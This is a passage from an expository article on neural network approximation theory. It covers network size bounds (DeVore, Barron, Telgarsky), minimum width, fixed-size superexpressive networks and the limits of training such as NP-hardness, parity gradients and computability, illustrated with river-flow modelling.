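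Hwang and colleagues also apply their theorem to robust classifiers, whose classifications do not change when the input changes slightly. Interval analysis, which tracks upper and lower bounds through a network, can prove that some networks are robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they report an accuracy of over 99 per cent for ordinary networks and less than 63 per cent for the best provably robust ones. Yet their theorem implies that if any robust classifier exists, some network makes the same predictions and interval analysis can prove that network is robust. The gap of more than 36 points must therefore come from the size of the networks, their training or the data, rather than from a limit on what networks of unrestricted size can represent.

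## Size: how many units the approximation takes

The universal approximation theorems guarantee that an accurate enough network exists, but they put no limit on its size. Cybenko ended the 1989 paper by asking how many units an approximation of a given quality needs and which properties of the target determine that number. Cybenko strongly suspected that the great majority of problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms" because of the curse of dimensionality, by which the required size grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

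### Counting cells

A modeller can divide the range of one input, from 0 to 1, into 10 cells of width 0.1 and store one value of the target for each. With ten inputs, the same spacing gives $10^{10}$ cells, which is Merriman's count. If the target never changes by more than the largest change in any input, the stored values are accurate to within 0.1. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a proof that turns such a table into a ReLU network with two hidden layers and on the order of $(1/\delta)^d$ units, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\delta$ is the side length of a cell.

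Ten billion numbers are manageable today, and many language models have more weights than that. But a spacing of 0.01 takes $10^{20}$ numbers, which at four bytes each would fill 400 million one-terabyte disks.

### A lower bound for smooth targets

A smooth target has similar values in neighbouring cells, so a cleverer method than a table may need fewer numbers. Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 how far such savings can go. Siegel (2024), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces*, explains their result and extends it. Consider all functions on the $d$-dimensional unit cube whose values and derivatives up to order $s$ stay below a fixed limit. A method with $n$ parameters consists of a rule that assigns $n$ numbers to each target and a rule that turns those numbers into a model. If both rules are continuous, the worst error over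 all these targets is at least a constant times $n^{-s/d}$. An error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ parameters or more. For ten inputs, leaving out the constant, this gives:

| Derivatives $s$ | Error 0.1 | Error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| 2 | 100,000 | $10^{10}$ |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |

The last row shows that the number of parameters grows slowly when a function of ten inputs has ten well-behaved derivatives. It does not show that ten parameters are enough, because the constant depends on $s$ and $d$.

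The proof is easiest to follow with a single parameter. The targets are all the combinations of two side-by-side bumps with heights between $-h$ and $h$, where at least one bump has full height, up or down. These pairs of heights form the outline of a square, and the mirror image $-f$ of any target $f$ lies halfway round it. Moving from $f$ to $-f$ along the outline reverses the sign of the difference between a target's parameter and its mirror image's parameter, so by continuity the difference is zero somewhere on the way. At that point a target and its mirror image get the same model, which must be off by at least $h$ for one of them.

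The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this argument to $n$ parameters and $n+1$ bumps. If the bumps share a $d$-dimensional cube, each is about $n^{-1/d}$ wide. The limit on derivatives restricts a bump of width $w$ to a height of about $w^s$, which gives the error of $n^{-s/d}$.

Splines achieve this rate, so networks cannot improve on it within these classes if both rules are continuous. Siegel shows that measuring the average error instead of the maximum does not improve the rate either.

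The continuity condition is essential because, as Siegel recalls, without it a space-filling curve can parameterise the whole class by a single real number. The condition is reasonable, since otherwise a tiny change in the target could require completely different weights, but a trained network need not satisfy it. For one hidden layer of logistic or ReLU units, the bound hardly depends on continuity. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) cites a theorem for the case $s = 1$ in which the number of units $N$ must satisfy $N \log N \ge c\,\varepsilon^{-d}$ for some constant $c$.

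Very deep ReLU networks can use fewer parameters. Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026) report in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* that about $\varepsilon^{-d/(2s)}$ parameters are enough, but each needs about $\varepsilon^{-d/(2s)}$ bits. With ten inputs, two derivatives and an error of 0.01, the number of parameters falls from $10^{10}$ to 100,000. Each has about 100,000 bits instead of the usual 32, so the total is again about $10^{10}$ bits.

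### Barron's theorem

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a class of targets for which the number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. Suppose that a target $f$ is a mixture of waves, where the wave with frequency vector $\omega$ has strength $|\hat f(\omega)|$. Barron's constant weights the strength of each wave by its frequency:

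$$C_f = \int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega.$$

If $C_f$ is finite, then for every $n$ there is a network $f_n$ with one hidden layer of $n$ sigmoid units such that

$$\int (f(x) - f_n(x))^2\,d\mu(x) \le \frac{(2rC_f)^2}{n}.$$

Here $\mu$ can be any probability distribution over inputs in a ball of radius $r$.

With $r = C_f = 1$, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 means a mean-square error of 0.01, so $4/0.01 = 400$ units are enough. For these values of $r$ and $C_f$, adding inputs increases the number of weights per unit but not the number of units. A network with ten inputs has 4,801 parameters. The ten-dimensional unit cube does not fit into a ball of radius 1, because its corners are 1.58 from its centre. With $r = 1.58$, the number of units rises from 400 to 1,000.

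The proof works like an opinion poll, whose accuracy depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country. Barron writes the target as an average over infinitely many units, each with an output of at most $2rC_f$ in absolute value. The average of $n$ randomly drawn units then has an expected squared error of at most $(2rC_f)^2/n$. At least one draw must have an error no larger than the expected error, so some network of $n$ units meets this bound.

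Traditional methods, such as polynomials of a given degree or splines on a given grid, choose $n$ functions in advance and fit only their output weights. Barron proved that for every such choice, some target in the class has a root-mean-square error of at least a constant times $n^{-1/d}$. With ten inputs, halving this error bound takes 1,024 times as many functions, while halving the bound for networks takes four times as many units. The difference arises because waves of the same frequency can run in exponentially many directions. Functions chosen in advance miss most of these directions, but a network can adjust its hidden weights to match those in the target. Kurkova's network lacks this advantage because Kolmogorov's construction fixes its hidden weights.

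The comparison is about rates, and the constant in the lower bound is very small. With Barron's constants and ten inputs, the two bounds prove an advantage for networks only beyond about a billion units, though the real advantage may begin with far fewer.

The bound on the number of units can also depend on the number of inputs, $d$, through $C_f$. Barron gives examples where $C_f$ is moderate, including the bell-shaped function $e^{-|x|^2/2}$, for which it is at most $\sqrt d$. But for functions that depend only on the distance from the origin, $C_f$ typically grows exponentially with $d$. If $C_f$ were $2^d$, the 400 units would become 420 million for ten inputs. A modeller cannot calculate $C_f$ for an unknown target function.

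Continuous derivatives up to order $\lfloor d/2 \rfloor + 2$ are enough to make Barron's constant finite, so the smoothness needed for this guarantee increases with the number of inputs $d$. For ten inputs, the order is seven. This is consistent with the lower bound of DeVore and his co-authors, $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$, which equals Barron's rate of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ when $s = d/2$. Barron's class therefore avoids the curse of dimensionality partly by becoming more restrictive as inputs are added.

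A large constant does not prove that the network must be large. The majority function outputs "yes" when at least half of its $d$ yes-or-no inputs are "yes". A single threshold unit computes it exactly, even though the sum of the absolute values of its Fourier coefficients grows faster than any fixed power of $d$.

### What depth adds

For some targets, extra layers reduce the number of units enormously. The standard example is the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half. It takes two ReLU units:

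$$\tau(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12).$$

Applying $\tau$ to its own output gives a graph with two tents, because $\tau$ folds the interval in half. It gives $x$ and $1-x$ the same value, so whatever the later layers compute appears twice, once in mirror image. Each further layer doubles the number of straight pieces, so twenty layers of two units make $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ pieces with 40 units. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so the same graph needs at least 1,048,575 units.

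River flow does not rise and fall half a million times as rainfall increases, but folding also helps with ordinary curves. On the same interval,

$$x^2 \approx x - \frac{\tau(x)}{4} - \frac{\tau(\tau(x))}{4^2} - \frac{\tau(\tau(\tau(x)))}{4^3} - \dots$$

Each new term doubles the number of straight pieces that join points on the parabola. Ten terms take ten layers of three units, two for the tent map and one for the running total. The resulting approximation joins 1,025 points on the curve and has an error of 0.00000024. A network with one hidden layer needs more than 700 units for the same accuracy. Because products can be written in terms of squares, deep ReLU networks can also compute polynomials with few units.

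Matus Telgarsky proved in 2016 that a network with few bends cannot closely approximate the graph with a million pieces, even though it does not have to reproduce every bend. As Mukherjee and Talukdar present the theorem, for every whole number $k$ there is a ReLU network with $2k^3 + 8$ layers and $3k^3 + 12$ units that differs by at least 1/64 on average from every ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units. For comparison, a model that always predicts a half differs from it by about a quarter on average. With $k = 20$, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and no 20-layer network with a million units can closely approximate it. With $k = 10$, however, the deep network has 3,012 units, and the theorem rules out only shallow networks with up to 1,024. The theorem proves that the deep network needs fewer units only from $k = 13$ onwards.

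Telgarsky's target varies with only one of its inputs, so its difficulty does not depend on the number of inputs. Also in 2016, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found functions of $d$ inputs that a network with two hidden layers can approximate with a number of units that grows like a power of $d$, whereas a network with one hidden layer needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$.

Their functions depend essentially only on the distance from the origin, and Barron's constant is typically exponential for such functions. Barron had already suggested giving the network the squares of the inputs as additional inputs. A function of $x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2$ then varies in only one direction, and its constant can be much smaller. An extra hidden layer can compute the squares instead.

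### Targets built from small parts

A river basin gives a less artificial example. Suppose that ten tributaries join two at a time, at nine confluences, before the river reaches the gauge. If the flow below each confluence depends only on the two flows entering it, the flow at the gauge is a function of ten inputs composed of nine functions of two inputs each. Tomaso Poggio and colleagues showed in 2017 that a deep network with the same tree structure can approximate each small function separately, using on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2/s}$ units instead of the $\varepsilon^{-10/s}$ needed for a general function of ten inputs.

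The errors of the nine parts can add up, so keeping the error at the gauge within 0.1 may require each part to be accurate to 0.1/9. For parts with one derivative, that accuracy takes a grid of about 90 by 90 cells for each confluence, or 72,900 cells in total, compared with $10^{10}$ for the general case.

This saving depends on the target function. Depth does not remove the exponential growth for smooth functions in general, as the bit counts for very deep networks showed. Mukherjee and Talukdar suggest that many problems in vision, language and speech have a hierarchical structure, which deep networks mirror. This hypothesis about those problems is plausible, but approximation theory cannot confirm it. Even where an efficient deep network exists, training may not find it.

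### How narrow a network can be

If a network may have any number of layers, each layer can be very narrow. Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke showed in 2017 that ReLU networks with one output need $d+1$ units per layer to approximate every continuous function of $d$ inputs. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) proves that networks with any continuous monotonic activation function, including the logistic sigmoid and tanh, need at least that many.

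A one-input network with one such unit per layer computes a function that only rises or only falls, so it cannot approximate $x^2$ between −1 and 1. A two-input network with two such units per layer cannot approximate a function that is 1 at a point and 0 on a ring around it. Its layers can bend, stretch and flatten the plane, but they cannot move the point out of the ring, and the weighted sum at the end cannot separate the point from a ring that surrounds it. A third unit per layer adds the dimension needed to lift the point out.

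*Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) notes that the minimum width also depends on the number of outputs and on the activation function. The exact minimum is known for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. A hydrologist using it with three inputs needs four units per layer to model one gauge and five to model four gauges.

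Minimum width does not limit total size, because the number of layers can grow without bound. A 2021 theorem by Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer gives sufficient widths and depths with nearly all the constants filled in. For a target function with ten inputs and slopes that change at a limited rate, one version of the theorem shows that a width of 3.3 trillion units is enough for every accuracy, with only the depth growing. In the other version, the depth grows slowly, and each layer has at least 148 billion units even at the coarsest setting. Much smaller networks may be enough, but the theorem does not prove that they are.

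### Eleven units for ten inputs

All the sizes so far grow as the permitted error shrinks. But with the sigmoid of Maiorov and Pinkus, described in the section on Kolmogorov's formula as a network, $9d+3$ units are enough for any accuracy. Ismailov later lowered this number to $3d+2$, and in 2018 Namig Guliyev and Ismailov reached the same number with a smooth sigmoid that a computer can evaluate. Ismailov uses this result to correct the widespread belief that higher accuracy always takes more units. All three constructions take the one-variable functions in Kolmogorov's formula from different stretches of one activation function's graph.

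Cheng and colleagues point out that the published counts leave out most of the first layer. In Guliyev and Ismailov's formula, each of the $2d+2$ units in the second layer has its own set of $d$ units in the first, but the published count of $3d+2$ includes only one of these sets. For ten inputs, that count is 32, whereas an ordinary network with this design has 242 units.

Ismailov conjectured that a network with $d$ inputs needs at least $3d+1$ units, but Cheng and colleagues have proved that the exact minimum is $d+1$ when $d \ge 2$. The first layer needs at least $d$ units, because with fewer, the inputs could move in some direction without changing what any unit receives. A single hidden layer of fixed size is not enough, whatever the activation function, so the network also needs at least one unit in a second hidden layer.

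Their network for ten inputs has ten units in the first layer and one in the second. With two inputs, the first layer has two units, which round the inputs down to a grid. With nine steps per input, the point $(0.27, 0.85)$ gives the products $9 \times 0.27 = 2.43$ and $9 \times 0.85 = 7.65$, which round down to 2 and 7. Their weighted sum $2 + 10 \times 7 = 72$ is the address of the cell. The bias of the last unit contains a very long whole number whose digits are the target's rounded values in all 100 cells. The activation function returns the digit at position 72.

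With ten inputs and the same grid, the number has $10^{10}$ digits. Cheng and colleagues shorten it by storing only the differences between neighbouring cells, each of which takes one of five values. The bias of one unit must still hold about 23 billion bits, or nearly three gigabytes. They tested their networks in exact arithmetic on six functions of two or three inputs. The stored number reached about ten million bits, and every error stayed within the guaranteed limit.

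Their activation function is discontinuous. For two inputs, they prove that no continuous activation function can reach the minimum of three units if the error must be small everywhere. The minimum for continuous activation functions is not yet known.

Simpler activation functions also work, with more units. Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, proves that networks of a fixed size can reach any accuracy using only sines and arcsines. Shen and Yang (2021), in *Deep Network Approximation*, use a continuous function based on a triangular wave, in 11 layers of width $36d(2d+1)$ for $d$ inputs, or 7,560 for ten inputs. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) shows that networks of this kind can match a target's slopes as well as its values. *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural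 networks* (2018) notes that such constructions rule out any general theorem that networks with several hidden layers and arbitrary activation functions need more and more units as the permitted error shrinks.

With one hidden layer, a contrived activation function reduces the number of units much less. Maiorov and Meir, in *On the near optimality of the stochastic approximation of smooth functions*, cite a lower bound on the error of order $n^{-s/(d-1)}$ for $n$ units, $d$ inputs and a target function with $s$ derivatives. With ten inputs, one derivative and an error of 0.1, that means about $10^9$ units instead of $10^{10}$.

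*On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the weights of a fixed-size network may have to be. The network has five layers and uses simple operations such as rounding down and taking reciprocals. For a target with one input, a slope of at most 1 and values between −1 and 1, the paper's bound on the largest weight at an error of 0.1 has 419 digits, while a table with 20 entries would achieve the same error.

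The number of units therefore measures complexity only if each unit can hold a limited amount of information. Cheng and colleagues make this precise by counting bits. At most $2^b$ different networks can be described with $b$ bits. Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov showed that covering all Lipschitz functions of $d$ variables (with a common limit on size and steepness) to within $\varepsilon$ takes at least $2^{c\,\varepsilon^{-d}}$ different functions, for some constant $c$. So for some targets the network needs at least $c\,\varepsilon^{-d}$ bits, whatever its activation function and whether or not its weights depend continuously on the target. The eleven-unit network is still subject to the curse of dimensionality, because a single bias has to store these bits.

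### What a modeller has to assume

This loophole is not available to ordinary networks. According to Fan and colleagues, Yarotsky also proved that fixed-size networks cannot reach arbitrary accuracy with most activation functions used in practice. Standard software also stores each weight in 32 bits or fewer. Under these conditions, the number of weights is a fair measure of how much a network can store.

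Continuity alone gives no bound on the number of weights. A ReLU network with one input and a single hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 straight pieces, so it cannot closely approximate a sine wave with a thousand oscillations, even though the wave is continuous. A deeper network can have more pieces, but a network of any fixed size has a maximum, and a sine wave with enough oscillations needs more. Limiting the target's steepness does give a bound, which is useful when there are few inputs. The hydrologist with three inputs needs about 1,000 cells for an error of 10% of the full range, and about a million for 1%.

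Rainfall-runoff models usually need inputs from many days, however, because water takes time to reach the river. Thirty days of three measurements make 90 inputs, and the same count gives $10^{90}$ cells. To reduce this number, the modeller has to make a stronger assumption about the target: that it has about as many well-behaved derivatives as there are inputs, that its Barron constant is moderate, or that it is built from functions of a few variables each. Strongly related inputs, such as rainfall at neighbouring gauges, may also fill only a small part of the cube, and a table needs entries only for that part.

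The function that describes a river's flow is unlikely to be very smooth, because flow can respond abruptly once the soil is saturated. It is more likely to be built from small parts, since hydrologists have long assumed that a catchment's past affects today's flow mainly through a few quantities, such as the water stored in the soil and underground. Xia's 35-parameter model is good evidence for this. Its short formula captures as much of the flow as a single neural network does, which no approximation theorem could have established.

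## Training: whether the weights can be found

Even if an accurate network of manageable size exists, someone has to find its weights. A computer stores each weight in a finite number of bits, so in principle it could try every combination. But at 32 bits each, the eight weights and biases of the two-unit rainfall network in the first section have $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$, combinations, which is far too many to try.

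Computer scientists call a class of targets computationally learnable if some procedure can find a good model for every target in the class in feasible time. "Feasible" usually means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the number of inputs.

The usual procedure is gradient descent. It starts from some list of weights and biases $\theta_0$ and repeats the step

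$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $L$ is the average loss, the gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss in each weight, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from one or a few examples at a time. In both versions, each step depends only on how the loss behaves very close to the current weights.

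### A good network that gradient descent never reaches

Two ReLU units represent the absolute value exactly, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Suppose that the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and that training starts from

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2).$$

For positive inputs, the first unit gives the right answer. The second unit is off everywhere, since $x - 2$ is always negative. For negative inputs both units are off, so the output is 0 instead of $|x|$, and the mean-square error is 1/6. All of this error comes from inputs where a slight change in the weights leaves both units off, so the gradient is zero and the weights never move. The starting point is also a local minimum, because no small change to the weights reduces the error, although a network of the same size with different weights has no error.

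*Learning Without Training* (O'Dowd, 2026) mentions an even worse outcome for the same target, in which a poor initialization leaves the network's output constant. Researchers call such a network "dead on arrival".

Extra units make the trap less likely. If the biases start at zero and each input weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, both units of a two-unit network face the same way half the time. With ten units, the probability that all of them face the same way is 1 in 512. Simulations in *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* had a similar result for a function of two strings of bits. A small deep network can compute this function exactly, but it was hard to train without a few extra units, mainly in the first hidden layer. Designing the first layer around the structure of the problem made the extra units unnecessary.

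### Three units are enough to make training hard

A better algorithm than gradient descent might avoid such traps, but there are limits to what any algorithm can do quickly. Blum and Rivest proved one such limit in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988). Their network has $n$ yes-or-no inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, and all three units are threshold units. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make this network classify every example in a given list correctly. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but a fast method for finding solutions would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

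The proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training set. In set splitting, some items must be divided into two groups so that no set on a given list falls entirely within one group. For three items and the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the network has three inputs, one for each item. It must output "no" for each item alone (100, 010 and 001) and "yes" for 000 and the two sets (110 and 011).

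Putting item 2 in one group and items 1 and 3 in the other solves the splitting problem and gives the weights. The first hidden unit is on when $3x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 > -\tfrac12$, the second when $-x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3 > -\tfrac12$, and the output is "yes" when both are on. Item 2 alone turns off the first unit, item 1 or item 3 alone turns off the second, and both stay on for the remaining examples. Blum and Rivest add three inputs and six examples that prevent the output unit from combining the hidden units in any other way. Suitable weights exist exactly when a valid split exists, so a fast training method would also solve the splitting problem quickly.

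The theorem is a worst-case result, so it implies that some training sets are hard but does not show that a hydrologist's records are among them. It also assumes that the network must give the right output for every training example, though J. Stephen Judd had already proved a similar result for larger and less regular networks that need to be right on only two thirds of the examples.

The hardness result also requires the number of inputs to grow. Suppose a hydrologist wants to predict "flood" or "no flood" from three measurements taken on each of 100 days. A plane can divide the 100 points in at most 323,600 ways, so a computer can check all of the possible pairs of hidden units, of which there are only about 50 billion.

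A training set that is hard to fit with one network may be easy to fit with another. Blum and Rivest give an example with two hidden units, in which the output unit must be on when exactly one hidden unit is on. Training this network is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But exactly one hidden unit is on when the weighted sums in the two units, minus their thresholds, have opposite signs, which makes their product negative. This product is a weighted sum of the inputs, their squares and their pairwise products, plus a constant. A single threshold unit that receives all of these terms can therefore classify the same examples, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. If the original network has 100 inputs, the squares and pairwise products add about 5,000 more.

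### Very wide networks

In 2018, Simon Du and three co-authors proved that gradient descent can fit a sufficiently wide network to any training set whose inputs all have length 1, with no two equal or opposite. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs with random initial weights. With a small learning rate, the training error falls to zero exponentially with high probability.

To see why, let $r$ be the list of the network's errors on its $N$ examples. If the steps are very small and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the errors change according to

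$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -Hr, \qquad H_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial \theta_k}\,\frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial \theta_k}.$$

The derivatives measure how strongly the prediction for each example responds to each weight. If the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ stays above some $\lambda > 0$, the sum of squared errors shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. In the absolute-value example, the derivatives are all zero for negative inputs, so the corresponding rows of $H$ are zero and the errors on those inputs never change. A wide network with random initial weights has many active units at every input. Because the correction is spread over many weights, each one moves only slightly, and $H$ stays close to its initial value throughout training.

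The width required by this proof grows as $N^6$ times further factors. For one year of daily records, $N = 365$ and $N^6$ is about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ units. Later proofs need fewer units, and in practice networks often reach zero training error with far fewer still. *Evaluation of Survival Outcomes of Endovascular Versus Open Aortic Repair*, a medical paper, cites a theorem of this kind for deep networks to support its methods and calls the assumptions "mild". The assumptions about the data are mild, but the theorem also requires a very large width.

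Zhao also points out that theorems in this "lazy training" regime may explain why very wide networks converge, but not how networks learn features, because the hidden units hardly change. The advantage of Barron's theorem over fixed functions comes from fitting the hidden weights to the target, but a network in the lazy regime behaves much like a weighted sum of fixed functions. A modeller therefore cannot combine Barron's small number of units with the guarantee that training will succeed.

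The 2018 theorem also applies to outputs that are pure noise, so it guarantees a fit to the records and not to the target.

### Parity and gradients without information

For some targets, the gradient contains almost no information about which function the network should learn. The standard example is parity on an unknown subset of $d$ yes-or-no inputs. The output is 1 if an even number of the inputs in the subset are "yes" and −1 otherwise.

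In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLUs on randomly chosen parities of $d$ inputs. Networks of this size can represent every parity exactly, but their accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as $d$ grew. With about 30 inputs, they did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

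Their explanation starts from the squared loss $\tfrac12(p - h)^2$, where $p$ is the network's output and $h$ is the target. The slope of the average loss in a weight $w$ is the average of $(p - h)\,\partial p/\partial w$ over all inputs. Only the average of $h\,\partial p/\partial w$ depends on the target. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of the averages of $h\,\partial p/\partial w$, summed over all $2^d$ parities $h$, therefore cannot exceed the average square of $\partial p/\partial w$. For a typical parity, the squared average is at most about $1/2^d$ of that bound.

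More generally, let $\mathcal H$ be a collection of uncorrelated targets, and let $G^2$ be a bound on the average squared length of the list of derivatives $\partial p/\partial w$. The variance of the gradient over the possible targets is then at most

$$\frac{G^2}{|\mathcal H|}.$$

With 30 inputs, the part of the gradient that depends on the parity is typically no larger than $G/32{,}768$. With 100 inputs, it is about $10^{-15}\,G$, far below what single-precision arithmetic can resolve. A deeper or wider network does not help unless $G$ also grows exponentially.

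The theorem covers the squared loss and common classification losses, and it assumes a random parity and a gradient averaged over all inputs. It is consistent with the convergence of very wide networks, because a wide network can fit a thousand examples of a parity and still do no better than chance on new ones. To guarantee learning the parity of 30 inputs by fitting every possible input, the 2018 proof would require a width of at least $(2^{30})^6$, or about $10^{54}$ units.

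A computer can learn parity easily by solving linear equations, provided that the outputs contain no mistakes. Each example gives one equation modulo 2, whose unknowns indicate which inputs belong to the subset. With 30 inputs, 40 random examples almost always determine the subset, and Gaussian elimination finds it at once.

Even gradient methods are not ruled out completely. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, stress that the 2017 result does not prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail, because gradients on individual random inputs contain enough information to recover the parity. They proved that stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm, if someone designs the network and its initial weights for that purpose. For parities, such a network would work much like a computer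 running an elimination program, and modellers do not train networks of that kind.

River flow is very unlike a parity, in which no input helps predict the output until all the other chosen inputs are known. More rain usually means more flow whatever the other measurements are, so the gradient is informative from the start of training.

Additional measurements can also make training easier. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small images, each containing a sloping line, and trained it to determine whether the number of upward-sloping lines was even or odd. When they trained the network on the final answer alone, it learned more slowly as the number of images grew, and with enough images it made no progress even in 20,000 steps. Networks that also received the direction of each line during training learned much faster, in 2,500 steps. By analogy, gauges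 at the confluences of a river might make a network easier to train than a single gauge at the outlet, even if the same weights would be good in both cases.

### When failure to approximate means failure to train

If a family contains no accurate network, training cannot find one. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that gradient descent on a deep network can also fail because shallower networks cannot approximate the target.

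Their main example uses Telgarsky's folded graph from the previous section, which only deep networks can represent with few units. The target alternates between 1 and −1 on $2^n$ stripes of equal width along one input. Gradient descent fails to learn it even with a network deep enough to represent it. Suppose that $\partial p/\partial w$ changes by at most $L\delta$ when the input moves by $\delta$. Because neighbouring stripes have opposite signs, their contributions to the gradient almost cancel, leaving an average of at most $L/2^{n+1}$. With 20 folds, there are about a million stripes, and the part of the gradient that depends on the target is below $5 \times 10^{-7}\,L$.

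The general theorem assumes inputs spread evenly over a cube and a number of weights that grows no faster than a power of $n$. If ReLU networks with two hidden layers, even ones wider than any fixed power of $n$, cannot do noticeably better than a constant output of zero, then gradient descent from a standard random start hardly reduces the loss in any feasible number of steps.

The theorem requires exact gradients, so it does not cover stochastic gradient descent, for which Abbe and Sandon's result makes a similar proof much harder. It also requires the trained network to have a differentiable activation function. This excludes the ReLU, although Malach and colleagues expect that the proof can be extended to it.

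Within these limits, the theorem greatly weakens the practical case for depth based on Telgarsky's example, because gradient descent cannot learn the function that best demonstrates the power of depth. The theorem does not apply to Eldan and Shamir's functions, since shallow networks seem able to approximate them at least crudely. It also gives no reason to doubt that a deep network could learn to predict the flow through a system of tributaries, since a shallow network can probably predict it roughly.

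Statistical-query algorithms, a large group, use averages over the data but never look at individual examples. Malach and colleagues prove that such an algorithm can learn a class of yes-or-no targets slightly better than guessing if and only if one fixed list of features can approximate every target in the class slightly better than guessing. The list must have a feasible length and the weights must not be too large. The existence of an approximation then implies learnability, because the features are already known and only their output weights remain to be found. However, a model that is only slightly better than guessing may be far from useful.

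### Networks that no algorithm can compute

*The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) gives examples of problems that, unlike those discussed so far, could not be solved even with unlimited time. They are like problems in magnetic resonance imaging, where a computer must reconstruct an image from fewer measurements than the image has pixels. A standard method selects, from the images that fit the measurements, one with the smallest sum of absolute pixel values.

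Minimising $|x_1| + |x_2|$ subject to $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 = 1$, where both coefficients are close to 1, shows what can go wrong. If $a_1$ is slightly larger, the solution is close to $(1, 0)$. If $a_2$ is slightly larger, it is close to $(0, 1)$. An algorithm that reads the coefficients digit by digit may find that they agree so far. It cannot keep reading until they differ, because they may be equal, so at some point it must return an answer. The next digit may then put the solution near either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, and any answer, including the midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$, is at least about 0.71 away from one of them.

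Colbrook and colleagues prove a much stronger version. For any whole numbers $K > 2$ and $L$, there is a class of problems in which accurate networks always exist, but:

- no algorithm can compute a network that is correct to $K$ digits, and random choices do not raise the probability of success above one half;
- some algorithm can reach $K - 1$ digits, but no limit on the amount of training data is enough for every case;
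- some algorithm can reach $K - 2$ digits with only $L$ items of training data.

They also trained two types of network on 8,000 samples of a problem with 20 unknowns. In the version where one correct digit was impossible, the errors were about 0.30 and 0.26. Increasing the precision of the data from 10 to 30 binary digits did not reduce these errors.

The theorem assumes that the data are available to any finite precision but never exactly. It also concerns specially chosen problems, and the difficulty lies in those problems rather than in the network, so other methods fail too. In the two-variable example, the compromise has a sum of 1, which is almost as small as the minimum. A modeller can easily find a small sum but cannot get close to the solution that achieves the minimum. Under conditions typical of magnetic resonance imaging, a nearly minimal value does imply a nearly correct image.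 For these cases, Colbrook and colleagues provide an algorithm that constructs stable networks, whose error falls exponentially with the number of layers until it reaches the noise level.

*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) identifies a similar barrier to training itself by proving that no algorithm can compute the weights that minimise the loss of a certain shallow network. Modellers may not need those exact weights, because networks with very different weights can compute almost the same function. A result for classifiers in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) is more worrying in practice. For many simple problems, training ReLU networks of a fixed architecture must produce classifiers that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate, stable classifiers exist.

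### What training reached in experiments

In *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, Adcock and Dexter (2020) measured the gap for ordinary functions by training ReLU networks on targets for which theorems guarantee that accurate ReLU networks exist. They used up to about 1,000 noise-free samples and repeated each test with 20 random sets of samples. The networks had up to 20 hidden layers and were trained with Adam, a popular variant of stochastic gradient descent. For comparison, they also used compressed sensing, which looks for a few important polynomials in a list of about 3,000.

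One target was a very smooth function of eight variables,

$$f(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\cos x_1 + \dots + \cos x_8}{64}\right).$$

Compressed sensing reached nearly eight correct digits, but no trained network got beyond three. On a less smooth function of eight variables, compressed sensing had an error of roughly 0.02, and the best networks had only about a fifth of that.

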